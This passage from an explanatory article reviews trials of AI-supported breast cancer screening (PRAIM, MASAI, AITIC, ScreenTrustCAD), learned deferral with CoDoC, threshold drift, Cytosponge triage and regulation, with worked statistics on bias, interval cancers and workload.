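These rates are estimates from a statistical model because the study did not randomly assign exams to the two groups. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer instead of the old software. Radiologists chose which to use for each exam, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the list of exams. Some cleared the normal exams in the AI viewer and then switched to the old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a synchronised zoom. As a result,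 59.4% of exams in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

An invented example shows how strong this bias can be even if the AI has no effect. Suppose 10,000 exams are tagged normal and contain no cancers, and another 10,000 are untagged and contain 120 cancers. Radiologists use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged exams and 40% of the untagged ones.

| | Exams | Cancers found | Per 1,000 | Per 1,000 after weighting |
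|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI viewer | 12,000 | 48 | 4.0 | 7.2 |
| Old software | 8,000 | 72 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

The last column uses overlap weighting, which Eisemann and colleagues chose after they learned of the problem. The method first estimates the probability $e$ that radiologists read an exam of a given kind with the AI viewer. Each exam in the AI group then gets the weight $1-e$, and each exam in the control group gets the weight $e$. Among the tagged exams, the 8,000 in the AI group have weight 0.2 and the 2,000 in the control group have weight 0.8, so each group has a total weight of 1,600. The two groups also have equal total weight among the untagged exams, so the false difference disappears.

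In PRAIM, $e$ depended on the AI's tag and on which radiologists read the exam. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.0, a gap of about 8%, compared with 17.6% after adjustment. The AI group also had more recalls before adjustment (44.5 per 1,000, compared with 38.4), so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on the adjustment.

Weighting can't correct for factors the model leaves out. For example, a radiologist might glance at an image, see something odd and switch software because of it. To test for remaining bias, Eisemann and colleagues ran the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%. The interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test could have missed a bias more than half the size of the reported effect.

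### If nobody had read the normal exams

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the normal tag had been final. They counted any cancer that radiologists found in an exam tagged normal as missed, and any recall from such an exam as avoided. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%.

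The AI group lost only 20 of its 1,679 cancers in this calculation, or about one for every 7,700 tagged exams. The true loss may be higher, because radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among fewer tagged exams, about one in 4,300. The normal tag may have made readers in the AI group less watchful, but the numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, so the difference could have other causes. Neither count includes cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

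The saving in time would also be smaller than the saving in readings, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 seconds on any other. Tagged exams made up 59% of the exams in the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

Detection rose in every subgroup that Eisemann and colleagues examined, by 12% for women in their fifties, 23% for those in their sixties, and 17% to 19% across levels of breast density. But of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Some of the extra diagnoses may therefore lead to treatment that the women didn't need. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

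### MASAI: one reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI score determined only how many radiologists would read an exam. The trial randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, which removes the self-selection that affected PRAIM. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a commercial system, Transpara, scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams meant to receive each score. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The 342 exams on which the software failed got standard double reading.

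The AI also gave advice. Radiologists saw the score and, after finishing their own reading, could turn on marks highlighting suspicious areas if the score was 8 or above. For the 1% of exams with the highest scores, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The trial therefore tested triage and advice together and can't separate their effects.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The table combines them with the earlier results.

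| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%, close to the 45% expected if nine exams in ten need one reader instead of two. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count AI-supported screening as non-inferior if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper limit is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority.

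The same interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial did not show a reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced 12% fewer interval cancers without mentioning this uncertainty, and the trade press also reported a reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the 12% difference non-significant. If the true rates were those observed, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, eleven times as many as MASAI had.

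The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 338/(338 + 82). If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next round, and some might never have caused harm.

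Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers mattered. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 were invasive, mostly small and without spread to the lymph nodes, and that the least aggressive grade of in situ cancer did not increase. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. But only the next screening rounds could show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

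### AITIC: exams that count as normal unread

The Spanish trial AITIC gave the AI the most authority. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises its results. The trial used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 31,301 women in Córdoba. In the AI strategy, exams that Transpara scored from 1 to 7 counted as normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every exam also went through standard double reading, so the trial compared both strategies on the same women.

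The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768, and found 15.2% more cancers, 228 instead of 198. The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. This 14.8% relative increase exceeded the trial's 5% margin, so the trial did not show that the AI strategy was non-inferior on recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it was non-inferior, which can't be right because the increase was nearly three times the margin. Based on the published rates, the AI strategy led to about 220 more recalls and 30 more cancers found.

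Nearly all of these changes came from ordinary digital mammography. The other women had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices.

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in recalls | +1.3 percentage points | about the same |
| Change in cancers found | +1.6 per 1,000 | about the same |
| Cancers in exams that the AI scored as low-risk | 2 | 9 |

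The last row shows the number of cancers that standard reading found in exams the AI strategy left unread. There was about one per 1,000 unread exams with tomosynthesis and about one per 5,400 with digital mammography. The stable detection rate for tomosynthesis does not reflect these missed cancers, because the AI strategy found enough others to offset them. A programme could use a lower threshold for tomosynthesis, much as Fumera and colleagues used separate thresholds for labels with different confidence errors.

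Comparing strategies on the same women gives a small trial a lot of statistical power. The two strategies agreed on 174 cancers, so the comparison depends only on the 54 that the AI strategy alone found and the 24 that standard reading alone found. The design also protected the women, since standard reading could still find a cancer in an exam that the AI had cleared.

That protection also prevents AITIC from comparing interval cancers between the two strategies. Once either strategy finds a cancer, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before the next round. A cancer that both strategies miss may become an interval cancer, but it counts equally against both. To get separate rates, researchers have to assign each woman to one strategy, as MASAI did. No trial has yet done this with exams that no human reads, so the most important risk of full hand-over remains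 unmeasured.

The table compares the studies. It also includes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two readers, as summarised by Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*.

| Study | What the AI decides alone | Change in readings | Change in cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | nothing | not measured | +17.6% |
| MASAI | whether one or two radiologists read the exam | −44% | +29% |
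| ScreenTrustCAD | one of the two readings | −44% | +4% |
| PRAIM, simulated hand-over | that 57% of exams are normal | −57% | +17% |
| AITIC | that 64% of exams are normal | −64% | +15% |

Workflows that gave the AI more authority needed fewer readings but did not find fewer cancers. However, the studies used different software, populations and control groups, so the table can't show which workflows are better. In every study except ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists also received some form of AI advice, which probably explains part of the increase in cancers detected.

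### CoDoC and learned deferral

None of these workflows estimates how likely a radiologist is to be right on a particular exam. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers and their partners published in 2023, did so without using the images. It needed only the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. From these it learned at which scores the clinicians had been more reliable than the AI, and it deferred new cases with those scores to clinicians.

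On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, with 66% less work for clinicians. It also reduced false positives by 5% to 15% in tuberculosis screening with three of five commercial AI systems. Like the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, these tests relied on clinicians' past answers.

PRAIM, MASAI and AITIC started before CoDoC appeared, so they could not have used it, but learned deferral has not become standard in later work either. In the British evaluation of Google's mammography AI, simulating the AI as a replacement for the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested the reverse of deferral, with the AI helping to decide cases about which radiologists were unsure. Flagging such a case if either the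 radiologist or the AI found it suspicious raised the area under the ROC curve from 83% for unaided radiologists to 88%.

### Fixed thresholds in changing programmes

Most screening workflows instead use a threshold fixed in advance. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, distinguishes thresholds taken from earlier data from those chosen to meet a target. ScreenTrustCAD used a score of 53.4 from an outside development set. Another study cleared all exams with scores up to 3 because this would remove about half of them. Such a threshold sets the workload but does not reflect where radiologists are strong or weak. Leibig and colleagues, by contrast, chose both thresholds according to the combined accuracy of AI and radiologists, although they kept the AI itself unchanged.

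A fixed score can also mean different things in different places. Scores of 1 to 7 would cover 70% of exams if each band held a tenth, but in Córdoba they covered 63.6%. When Google's AI went live at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted and the threshold needed recalibration. The same evaluation found no systematic disparities between demographic groups, but a threshold that no longer fits would have to be rechecked for each group.

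Software updates cause similar problems. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two readers. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

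*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study called GEMINI, modelled several workflows. One would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening found, while another would have cut it by 37% and missed none. A difference of one cancer is too little evidence that the second workflow's threshold is safer.

### A cell test for the oesophagus

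Triage by finding and confidence also works outside breast imaging. Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. Doctors can look for it with a Cytosponge, a small sponge on a string that the patient swallows and that collects cells as it is pulled back up. The test is easier on patients than an endoscopy, but it gives pathologists a lot of material to examine.

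*The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Early Cancer Diagnosis* describes how Gehrung and colleagues trained networks to check the quality of Cytosponge slides and detect Barrett's oesophagus. They sorted the results into eight categories according to the finding and the model's confidence. Five of the categories could be fully automated, leaving pathologists to review the other three. As in decision referral, the system can settle both positive and negative cases when it is confident. It checks slide quality separately because a slide with too few cells of the right kind can look negative even if the patient has the condition.

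### What programmes may leave unread

A system can be approved for sale without being approved to make decisions. Vara's software has the CE certification that the European Union requires for medical devices, which covers displaying mammograms and sorting them in advance. The German screening programme still requires two radiologists to read each exam. Eisemann and colleagues call for guidelines on when AI-supported reading may replace this double reading and who is legally responsible.

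Professional bodies have been cautious. In recommendations for the European Society of Breast Imaging, Schiaffino and colleagues describe all commercial AI tools for breast imaging as optional aids, which radiologists may overrule without giving a reason in their report. The group also says that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided that programmes keep monitoring recalls, biopsies and detection. The group published the recommendations in August 2025, before the final results of MASAI and AITIC, and cited the lack of long-term outcomes as a reason for caution.

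Screening programmes have begun to replace one of their two human readers with AI while keeping the other. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening. DenseBreast-info, an educational website, says that AI is replacing the second reader in Europe, but that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

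Letting an AI clear exams without a radiologist would require replacing other things radiologists do. In MASAI, they could ask for a new image if the first was blurred or the breast was badly positioned, and they could recall a woman because of symptoms she had reported. An AI that clears an exam from its score alone may do neither. The AITIC researchers say in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* that programmes would first need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance. Such monitoring would require people to read some of the cleared exams, or a wait of up to two years for interval cancers to appear.
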